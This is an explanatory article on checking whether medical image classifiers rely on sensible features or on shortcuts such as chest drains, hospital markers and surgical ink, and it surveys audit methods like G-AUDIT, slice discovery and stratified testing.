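# How to check that learned image models rely on sensible features in high-stakes use

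## Why good test results do not show what an image model relies on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for a label, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. In medical imaging, the program is often a convolutional neural network, which processes the image through layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Developers train the network on labelled images instead of specifying which patterns it should use. They run the images through the network and measure how far its scores are from the labels. A training procedure then repeatedly makes small changes to millions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. A visual pattern that the network comes to use through this training is called a learned feature.

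Even with full access to an image model's parameters, people cannot tell what it relies on by reading them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters and acknowledged that the available tools for identifying which features drove its predictions were inexact.

Training only improves a model's agreement with the labels. A hazy white patch in the lung is an expected feature for pneumonia, meaning one that experts accept as evidence for the label. The style of lettering in the corner of the film is not evidence of pneumonia, but if one hospital uses that lettering and also has far more pneumonia, the lettering predicts the label, and the model will learn to use it as readily as the haze. A feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence for it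 is called a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists several other names for this, including "Clever Hans behavior", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

### What a test set measures

Developers test a model on images it was not trained on. Zech and colleagues, for instance, split the patients from two of their hospital systems into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, with no patient in more than one group. This guards well against memorisation but not against shortcuts, because all three groups come from the same archive. If the lettering is correlated with pneumonia in the training images, the same will be true of the test images, so a model that uses the lettering will still score well.

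The usual metrics cannot show which features a model relies on. Sensitivity is the share of images with the condition that the model flags. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that it does not flag. Both depend on the score threshold above which the model flags an image. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. All three metrics compare the model's outputs with the labels and do not take into account how the model produced those outputs.

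The problem appears under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. If the lettering changes, or is no longer associated with the disease, the old test score no longer indicates how well the model will perform.

### The drain detector

Suppose a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, detects only chest drains. These are tubes that doctors often push through the chest wall to let the air out. A drain is easy to spot on an X-ray, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line.

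A classifier that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) only by the presence of a chest drain can still get respectable test results. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 images with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without. A drain appears in 800 of the positive images, because they were taken after treatment had begun, and in 50 of the negative images, where it was put in for some other reason. The classifier flags those 850 images, which gives a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and, counting ties as half, an AUROC of 0.875. In an emergency department where patients arrive without drains, it would flag nobody. If 2% of those patients had a collapsed lung, it would miss them all and still be 98% accurate.

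A test at a second hospital might not help, because doctors there also put in drains and their archive would contain much the same pattern. The important difference is between X-rays taken before treatment and those taken after it.

These figures are invented to illustrate a real concern. Zech and colleagues pointed out that chest tubes often appear in the pneumothorax images of a large public archive. They warned that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax and miss patients who still need a tube, but they did not test this. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a later paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, lists models using chest tubes as a proxy for pneumothorax among the documented cases.

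### Three documented failures

Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia detection on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

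A rule that ignores the image and ranks every patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate reaches an AUROC of 0.861. It works because, judging by the overall rates, a little under three quarters of all pairs of a positive and a negative case consist of one Mount Sinai patient and one NIH patient. Within a single hospital the rule is useless, and the jointly trained network also did much worse there, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

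A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right were strong clues, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished images taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

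To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899, even though the model got worse at detecting pneumonia in the Indiana images, where its AUROC fell to 0.641.

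The study has weaknesses. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the external figures are imprecise (the 0.815 has a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885). The hospitals also used different labelling rules, and Mount Sinai's labels counted cases where a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, so performance does not always fall elsewhere. But the label rules and the patients stayed broadly the same across the engineered training sets, so differences in either are unlikely to explain that experiment's results.

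Comparing hospitals changes many things at once, so a cleaner test is to change one thing in the image and keep the patient the same. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports such a test on a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas through a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier), drew on the skin with violet surgical ink, and photographed the same lesions again. They then cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

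| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

Ink more than tripled the false-alarm rate, calculated from the specificities, but barely changed the AUROC. A reader who saw only the AUROC would have judged the device robust. The AUROC reflects only the order of the scores. If ink raises the scores of moles and melanomas alike, that order largely survives, but more moles score above a fixed threshold and are flagged as melanomas.

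Why the ink mattered is less certain. The researchers suggest a plausible possibility, that markings were more common on melanomas in the training images. Cropping also removed more than ink, since the model did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones. The sensitivities are imprecise because they are based on only 23 melanomas.

The most extreme case came in 2020, when many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal paper 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that these groups had typically taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis, which the researchers call worst-case confounding.

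DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays because, as DeGrave told Physics World, the original developers had published directions but not the trained networks. One training set combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other came from hospitals in and around Valencia, and the team had expected it to be safer. Both models had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when each was tested on the other data set. The models lost roughly half or somewhat more of their advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The university's press account says, less precisely, that accuracy fell by half. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap did not close when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had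 noted signs of the disease.

To find the features responsible, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, overlays that score each image region by its supposed influence on the output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model gave the negative image odds of about one in a million for COVID-19 with its own marker, but even odds with the other one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had so large an effect. The positive image stayed positive after the swap, at lower odds, so the model was not relying on the marker alone. The team also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. The altered images had denser lungs, a genuine sign of disease, but also changed markers and borders. In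 2023, DeGrave and other researchers used generative networks in the same way on dermatology classifiers.

Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, nearly as well in new hospitals as in old ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a model can rely on it and still pass the external test. So although a drop in score at a new hospital is a reason to suspect a shortcut, a steady score doesn't rule one out. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, but this is an inference, since nobody measured how much each feature contributed to the score that remained at new hospitals.

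Some of these features can be related to the disease and still mislead a doctor. In an Allen School (2021) article, DeGrave gave the example of a system that rates COVID-19 as more likely because a patient appears elderly. Older patients may well have had COVID-19 more often, but a doctor who has already allowed for the patient's age, and assumes the output is based on the lungs, would count age twice.

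DeGrave thought the models were rarely, if ever, used clinically, though several hospitals had deployed at least one of them, COVID-Net, and it remained unclear for what purpose.

### How often anyone checks

These cases are old, and their networks are small by current standards, but the problem extends beyond one disease and one generation of software. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that software used to prepare brain scans by removing the skull introduced cues that the network then used as a shortcut. Outside medicine, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists backgrounds, textures and watermarks among the features that image classifiers have exploited.

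*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analyses 37 of them in detail. These numbers don't show how often models rely on shortcuts, because the review collected papers on finding and fixing shortcuts, which are not a sample of models in use. The review also found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcuts, so most published models have not been checked for them.

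The review sorts the methods researchers use for such checks into three groups. Model-centric methods, broadly, probe the trained network, data-centric methods examine the images and labels, and a third group uses measures of uncertainty and bias. A heat map of the drain detector would be model-centric, and a count of drains among the positive images would be data-centric.

### What an audit adds, and when it matters

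Accuracy testing measures how often a model is right on images like those in the test set. An audit of features shows what the model's output depends on, which gives a basis for predicting how it will behave on images that no test set contains. For the drain detector, an auditor could score the 200 positive images without a drain separately and find a sensitivity of zero, or erase the drain from a positive image and see the score drop sharply. Neither step needs data from an emergency department, but someone must first suspect the drain or run a search that finds it.

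An audit does not replace accuracy testing. Zech and colleagues' balanced model had no difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals to rely on, but it was still mediocre at detecting pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.739.

Whether the extra work is worth it depends on how the model is used. A setting is high-stakes when a wrong output can lead to serious harm and nobody is likely to catch the error in time. The drain detector would do little damage sorting old X-rays for a research archive, where a student can throw out the mistakes. In an emergency department that reads flagged X-rays first, it would send every patient with an untreated collapsed lung to the back of the queue. If a pedestrian detector in a moving car makes a mistake, there may be no time for anyone to correct it.

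## Stating expectations for features nobody specified

Erasing the chest drain from an X-ray only works as a test if someone has said beforehand whether and how the model's score should change. An expectation is a testable claim like this about how a model's output should or should not depend on something in the image. Engineers can look up the expectations for ordinary software in its specification. A trained image model doesn't have one, so an auditor has to write the expectations after training, using what specialists know about the disease, the equipment and the place where the model will be used.

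### What a specification would have done

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must achieve, has a compact way of showing what is missing. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take it from earlier work by Zave and Jackson. Domain assumptions (D) describe the surroundings and hold whatever the machine does. Requirements (R) describe what people want to be true once the machine is running. The specification (S) describes what the machine itself must do. The three should fit together like this:

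D, S ⊨ R

In words, if the assumptions hold and the machine does what the specification says, the requirements follow.

In the collapsed lung example, the requirement is to flag emergency patients who have the condition. A hand-written program might have the specification "flag any image where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall", which assumes that the edge is visible on the X-ray. The drain detector in effect has the specification "flag any image with a drain". That meets the requirement only if every patient with a collapsed lung already has a drain, an assumption no doctor would accept. But nobody can see this problem until they know the specification, and in a trained model it is hidden in the parameters.

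Bennaceur and colleagues tried the scheme on a simulated car, with a learned pedestrian detector connected to a simple braking rule. The detector recognised adults fairly consistently in clear conditions but never recognised children with enough confidence to trigger braking. Children cross roads, so the fault lay in S, and the team retrained the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians. In normal weather, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero. For extreme fog, the sensible repair may instead be to change D to say that the car should not drive itself in such weather. The experiment was small (five runs per pedestrian type in moderate fog), but it shows why a failed test doesn't always mean that the model needs retraining.

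Carmakers have long experience writing requirements, but they still struggle to write them for perception systems. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The engineers could start with a safety goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and divide it among the parts of the car, but they got stuck when specifying the learned component and its data.

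One participant said the huge range of possible images made it hard to settle on a single set of requirements. Another did not know how to define coverage for child pedestrians, and asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" Numerical targets were also hard to set, because it was unclear whether a detector is good enough if it finds every pedestrian but half its detections are false. The labels were uncertain too, since annotators were confused about which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. One engineer warned that a slight error in one part can make the whole system fail instead of making it slightly worse, so it is difficult to decide how much error to allow in each part.

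Some of these teams start with rough requirements, test the car in many scenarios and revise the requirements as they learn. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and open calls to the Swedish car industry, and the interviews left out the companies' actual targets because they were confidential. So the study is good evidence of why specification is hard, but weaker evidence of how widespread each difficulty is.

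### Four forms of expectation

Nobody can write all of S for a learned model, but people can write parts of it. Each part should state the change to the image, the kind of images the change applies to, the output to measure, and the result that would count as a failure. Four forms cover most of the expectations specialists want to state.

A directional expectation is a claim about which way the output should move when a feature changes. For example, if the border of a mole becomes more irregular and everything else stays the same, the melanoma score should go up. This suits medicine because it doesn't require an exact figure. A dermatologist can say that an irregular border is worse, but not by how many points.

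A tolerance expectation limits how much a model's output may change when something irrelevant changes. For example, surgical ink around a mole should raise the share of benign moles that the model flags by no more than, say, two percentage points. The device in the skin-marking study would fail this test, since its specificity fell by 38 points. But it would pass if the expectation instead allowed AUROC to fall by up to 0.05, because its AUROC fell by 0.047. The choice of output therefore matters as much as the size of the tolerance. Where nobody can justify a number, one option is to base it on how much of the same change human readers tolerate.

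A sufficiency expectation is that the relevant region should be enough by itself. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped chest X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs and trained a network to detect disease from the crops. Its AUROC was 0.763, against 0.764 for a network trained on whole images. On X-rays from another hospital system, the two networks scored 0.738 and 0.742. So the rectangle, which also includes the heart and much of the spine, holds nearly all the information the network needs. This does not show that a network trained on whole images uses only that rectangle. To test that, an auditor would have to give the crops to the network trained on whole images, and a drop in performance might only mean that it had never seen a cropped image.

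Conversely, a necessity expectation is that performance should fall to chance when the relevant region is removed. If someone blacks out the lungs, a pneumonia model should have an AUROC of about 0.5. Accuracy is the wrong measure here, as it was for the drain detector in the emergency department. The expectation also has to allow for real signs of disease outside the region, and for the outline of the blacked-out area, which still shows the shape of the lungs.

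The two region-based forms of expectation can miss the drain detector. The end of a chest drain lies over the lung on an X-ray, so the detector could do well on the lungs alone and much worse without them, just as a good model would. Detecting the problem requires an expectation about the drain itself.

### Three lists of features

An auditor has to know what specialists think of each feature before choosing which form of expectation to use, and can record their views in three lists: expected features, shortcuts, and undecided features. Expected features mostly lead to directional expectations, and shortcuts lead to tolerance expectations. Undecided features are those the model uses but experts cannot yet accept or dismiss.

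| Task | Expected | Shortcut | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in a skin photograph | Asymmetry, irregular border, uneven colour, large diameter | Surgical ink, the mere presence of a ruler | Sun damage in the surrounding skin |
| High blood pressure in a heart MRI | Thickened muscle wall of the left ventricle | Image noise typical of one scanner | Fat in the abdomen or chest wall |

The entries show where each feature would start if an audit found that a model used it. For melanoma, the first list comes from the ABCDE rule, a memory aid for deciding which moles need a closer look. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter (more than about 6 mm) and evolving (change over time). Researchers have used the rule and a tool called SemanticLens to audit a melanoma model.

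Not all five letters of the ABCDE rule can be turned into tests of an image model. A single photograph cannot show that a mole is evolving, so a doctor has to supply that information separately. Measuring diameter requires a known scale, which a cropped and resized photograph lacks unless it includes a ruler. The model can legitimately use the ruler to measure size, but if it raises the score just because a worried doctor laid one down, it is using a shortcut. Some melanomas are small, symmetrical and a single colour, so the expectation should be that irregularity raises the score, not that every melanoma the model flags must look irregular.

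Sun damage is on the undecided list because it raises the risk of melanoma but is evidence about the patient more than about the mole. A model that uses it risks the same double counting as with the patient's age in the COVID-19 example.

The heart example comes from *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for swapping parts of the heart between scans. Doctors looking for signs of high blood pressure in a heart MRI expect thick muscle around the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. The directional expectation is therefore that the predicted likelihood of high blood pressure rises with the thickness of this muscle.

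Guo and colleagues trained a network on 18,434 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then took 100 scans, 21 that the network had labelled as showing high blood pressure and 79 that it had not, and swapped heart parts between the two groups in every possible pairing. Three parts can be swapped in seven combinations, which gave 23,226 altered scans. Swapping more parts generally changed more predictions. Swapping only the muscle wall, which accounts for a seventh of the altered scans, or 3,318, changed no predictions.

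The result says little about whether the model uses wall thickness, the feature that doctors look at first, even though the model appears to ignore it. The cardiologist who reviewed the results had another explanation, which was that the muscle encloses the chamber, so replacing one also changes the other. The altered scans showed hearts that could not exist. The team also chose scans by the label the model had given them and not by wall thickness, so the new wall was not necessarily thicker. They counted only changes of label, so they would have missed a score that moved in the right direction without crossing the threshold. The model was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.65. The result is a reason to design a better test.

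The same cardiologist hoped that the model was not just relying on abdominal fat. Yet fat, weight and body-mass index are all possible indicators of high blood pressure. Whether fat is a sensible feature depends on what the model is for. A clinic that has already weighed its patients gains nothing from a model that estimates their weight from a scan, but the same feature might be useful to a research project that has only scans.

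### Signals that experts do not know

The lists assume that specialists know what counts as evidence, and sometimes they don't. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, give examples of networks that found something new. One predicted blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina, and another predicted patients' pain from X-rays of their knees. An auditor who treated every unfamiliar feature as a shortcut would have rejected these findings, and a model stripped of such signals might serve patients worse. This is the best argument against auditing by expectation, and the reason for having an undecided list.

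*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) provides striking evidence that networks detect things radiologists do not. The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and it stayed high when the team tested chest X-ray networks on images from other hospitals. The article treats it as accepted that radiologists cannot do this, but it describes no experiment in which they tried.

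The obvious explanations did not account for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The signal was also spread out, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. They still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

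The experiments by Gichoya and colleagues show only that race is detectable. They don't establish whether disease models use race, although the paper says that models "appear to make use of this capability". They also don't establish whether race would be valid evidence of disease.

Glocker and colleagues show how easy it is to conclude that a disease network uses race when its features merely allow race to be predicted. A common check is to take a trained disease network, freeze everything except its last layer, and train a new last layer to predict race. If that works, the network seems to have learned race. On one large archive, the check gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even one with random parameters gave 0.67 to 0.75. The new layer can combine the same features differently from the old one, so its success reveals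 very little about what the old one did. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

Sutariya and Petersen's results support the same conclusion. When they blacked out everything but the lungs and a margin around them, race became harder to infer from the network on X-rays from the second hospital system (the AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.566). If the network had been using race to diagnose, one might have expected the differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups to shrink. The average difference was 0.079 with the masks and 0.078 without.

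Later work also makes the racial signal look less like unknown biology. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, argues that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, while predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. Neither result settles what Gichoya and colleagues' networks had found in chest X-rays. But both show that a signal experts cannot see may still come from how or where the images were taken or who was in them, so a feature should not be presumed sensible just because nobody can explain it.

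### Moving a feature off the undecided list

The three questions require different evidence. Training a network to predict a feature is enough to show that the feature is detectable. Showing that a model uses the feature requires changing it in the image, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the output changes. Showing that the feature is valid requires evidence about the disease. The model cannot provide that evidence, however accurate it is, because a shortcut can also make a model accurate.

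Specialists can at least say what to look for. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, showed panels the visual features that had most affected a set of medical classifiers. The panels included a doctor from the relevant specialty, machine-learning engineers and social scientists. Some features were familiar, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Others were confounders. Underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality, and eye makeup with predictions of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A few, including differences between men's and women's retinas, were new but physiologically plausible. The panels' conclusions were hypotheses for later studies to check, so a panel's plausible explanation is not enough to reclassify a feature.

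Eye makeup is easy to test by photographing the same people with and without it on the same morning. Their haemoglobin will be practically the same in both photographs, so if the score changes, the model uses makeup and makeup goes on the shortcut list.

Most undecided features can't be physically removed. For those, someone needs to measure the feature directly, without knowing the diagnosis, and check whether it predicts a diagnosis made by other means, such as a biopsy or a blood-pressure cuff. The check should compare patients of similar age and sex who were imaged on the same equipment and at the same stage of treatment. If the association disappears, the feature was probably a proxy for one of those things and should be classed as a shortcut. If the association holds, and holds again at a hospital with different patients and practices, there is a good case for calling the feature expected,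 even before anyone can explain the biology.

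## Searching the data and subgroup results for possible shortcuts

A list of expected features and shortcuts includes only what people thought to write down, so it can miss shortcuts that nobody expected. For example, Dartmouth Health describes networks that could "predict" from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Neither habit plausibly affects how a knee looks, so the networks had presumably picked up something else that differed between the groups.

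An auditor can look for unlisted features by checking which details in the records that accompany the images tend to occur with the label. Once a model is trained, the auditor can also search its results for groups of images on which it does unusually well or badly.

### Ranking the recorded attributes

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that searches a data set for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It uses the images, their labels and any recorded attributes. An attribute may describe the patient, such as age or sex, or how the image was made, such as the clinic, the camera or the year. An attribute can serve as a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a network can recover it from the image, since the network isn't given the records. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately.

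Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

Utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

MI stands for mutual information. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two labels are equally common and 0 when all images have the same label. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after learning the attribute. In the invented test set for the drain detector, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | A) is about 0.52 bits, so the presence of a drain has a utility of 0.48. G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories, since an attribute with many categories will match the labels somewhat by chance.

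Detectability requires some training. The auditor splits the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the image, and applies it to the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the auditor has a prediction (Â) for every image from a network that did not train on it. Then:

Detectability = MI(A; Â)

This can go wrong if a network can predict the attribute from the disease itself. For example, it could predict that a patient has a drain by detecting the collapsed lung. G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on positive images and another on negative images, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

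That separation is a mistake when the label results from what the data describe, such as when a model predicts death from intensive-care records. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease. Looking only at deaths would make injury and disease seem related even if they were unrelated among patients in general. In these cases, G-AUDIT trains on all the records together.

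The attributes with both high utility and high detectability are the most likely shortcuts. Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, which they divided into malignant and benign. They excluded images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
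| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three leading attributes are unrelated to the patient. Image height and width probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks were inferring the original size from other traces in the picture. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but by itself provided no information about the label. A model could still perform worse on some skin colours. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two that are informative only in combination.

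The utilities look tiny and are hard to compare between data sets. To relate them to model performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the diagnosis. They trained a model at each setting and tested it both with the same relation and with the relation reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the leading attributes, the reversal lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was fully visible and the relation reversed completely. A more ordinary change, such as a new camera at one clinic, would usually lower the AUROC less.

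### Why a high rank is only a hypothesis

G-AUDIT does not examine the diagnostic model, so it cannot show what that model uses. It also cannot separate shortcuts from expected features. For example, if the dataset had included how irregular each mole's border was, that attribute might well have ranked first in the table, even though dermatologists would want a model to use it.

A network's features can reveal an attribute that its diagnoses may not use, as with race in Glocker and colleagues' tests. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* examines this in foundation models, large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. The researchers measured how well they could recover each characteristic from a network's internal features, and how much the disease predictions depended on the part of those features that a linear formula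 could attribute to the characteristic. Sex was recoverable with an AUROC of 0.942, but its contribution was practically zero. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but contributed 0.018, about twelve times as much as race. A linear method can miss more complicated kinds of dependence.

Methods that search a network's internal features can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* tries to solve this problem by combining methods and counting how many flag an attribute. Its software offers more than 20 detection methods, and the researchers compared 13 that need only a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three methods raised a flag every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but the same rule would have missed the weakest artificial shortcut, which only 5 of the 12 flagged.

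The counts on real chest X-rays need the same caution. In one archive, 5 of 13 methods flagged race, but three of those always raise a flag, which leaves 2 of 10. The researchers suggest that disagreement between methods reveals how a network stores an attribute, since simple linear tests found sex but missed race. That is possible, but two methods are weak evidence for it. An auditor who wants to count how many methods agree should first run each one on data known to contain no shortcut and drop any that still report one.

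Both G-AUDIT and *SHORTKIT-ML* depend on recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues say their procedure would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but it could do so only if the archive records which patients have drains. Researchers studying drains in two large public archives first had to have people label the drains.

### Grouping images by the model's errors

Slice discovery does not need a list of attributes. It sorts images into groups that look similar to the model and picks out the groups on which the model does worst. A slice here is a group of images, not a cross-section of a body scan. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied their version to chest X-rays from the NIH archive and CheXpert, another large public collection. It has four steps:

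1. Run the images through the trained network and keep the numbers from the layer just before the final one.
2. Reduce these to 128 numbers with a small extra layer, trained on the same diagnosis so that it keeps the information that matters to the output.
3. Group images with similar numbers, handling positive and negative images separately so that missed cases and false alarms do not mix.
4. Rank the groups by the model's error, then look at the images in the best and worst ones.

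The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the label (1 or 0). A positive image with a score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and one with a score of 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64. The Brier score can be calculated even for a group containing only positive images, whereas AUROC requires negatives to compare them with. The researchers also resampled each group to avoid picking out one that had high error only by chance.

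For pneumothorax, the groups differed in how many images showed chest drains. Olesen and colleagues write that the worst group of positive images had more drains than average. A drain shortcut would produce the reverse, so this may be a slip. Their direct check gave a clearer result, with the model giving higher scores to images with drains in both archives, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung.

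Drains may also explain a known difference in how well such models work for men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, against 14.7% of the women, so a model that relied on drains would raise more false alarms among men. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set, but not on one where drains were equally common in both. The researchers conclude that drains caused much of the gap. The rates of other illnesses also differed between the best and worst groups, but the researchers did not test that explanation separately.

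When the researchers looked through the best and worst groups for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, they also noticed heart-monitor (ECG) wires, which they had not expected. They then labelled 100 random images from each group.

| Images | ECG wires in the worst group | ECG wires in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

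The model did well when wires and disease went together and badly when they did not, as expected if it used the wires. But patients on heart monitors are often sicker and more likely to be X-rayed in bed, so the model may have responded to something else about those images. Erasing the wires would better test whether the model relied on them. Still, 400 labels were enough to find a possible shortcut that nobody had recorded.

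Slice discovery can find a shortcut only if the shortcut and the diagnosis disagree in some images, so it misses the most dangerous shortcuts. If every positive image in the archive had a drain and no negative image did, a model that only detected drains would make no errors, and there would be no group with a high error rate to find. Someone also has to recognise what the images in a group have in common, which may be impossible if the feature is too subtle to see.

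### Testing within strata and against a simple baseline

The simplest way to check a suspected shortcut is to test the model separately on images with the feature and images without it. Each set is called a stratum. Suppose a new pneumothorax classifier uses drains but can also recognise a collapsed lung to some extent. Its developers test it on the same invented set of 2,000 images as the drain detector. The AUROCs below treat the classifier's yes-or-no flag as its score and count ties as half.

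| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 84.4% | 93.6% | 0.89 |
| 850 with a drain | 98% (784 of 800) | 10% (5 of 50) | 0.54 |
| 1,150 without a drain | 30% (60 of 200) | 98% (931 of 950) | 0.64 |

The classifier is only slightly better than chance among patients with drains and misses 70% of the untreated cases, even though its overall result looks good. Comparing it with a simple drain detector would also have raised suspicion, because the classifier's AUROC is only 0.015 higher.

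The shortcut may not explain all of the low sensitivity in patients without drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder for anyone to see. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could compare the model's sensitivity to pneumothoraces of similar size with and without drains, or ask radiologists to read the same images.

Small strata also give imprecise results. Only 50 negative images have a drain, so the specificity of 10% has a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. If the auditor also split those 50 images by sex and across five hospitals, each of the ten groups would have five images on average, and the results would be nearly worthless. It is usually better to choose a few strata based on a definite suspicion and collect more images for them.

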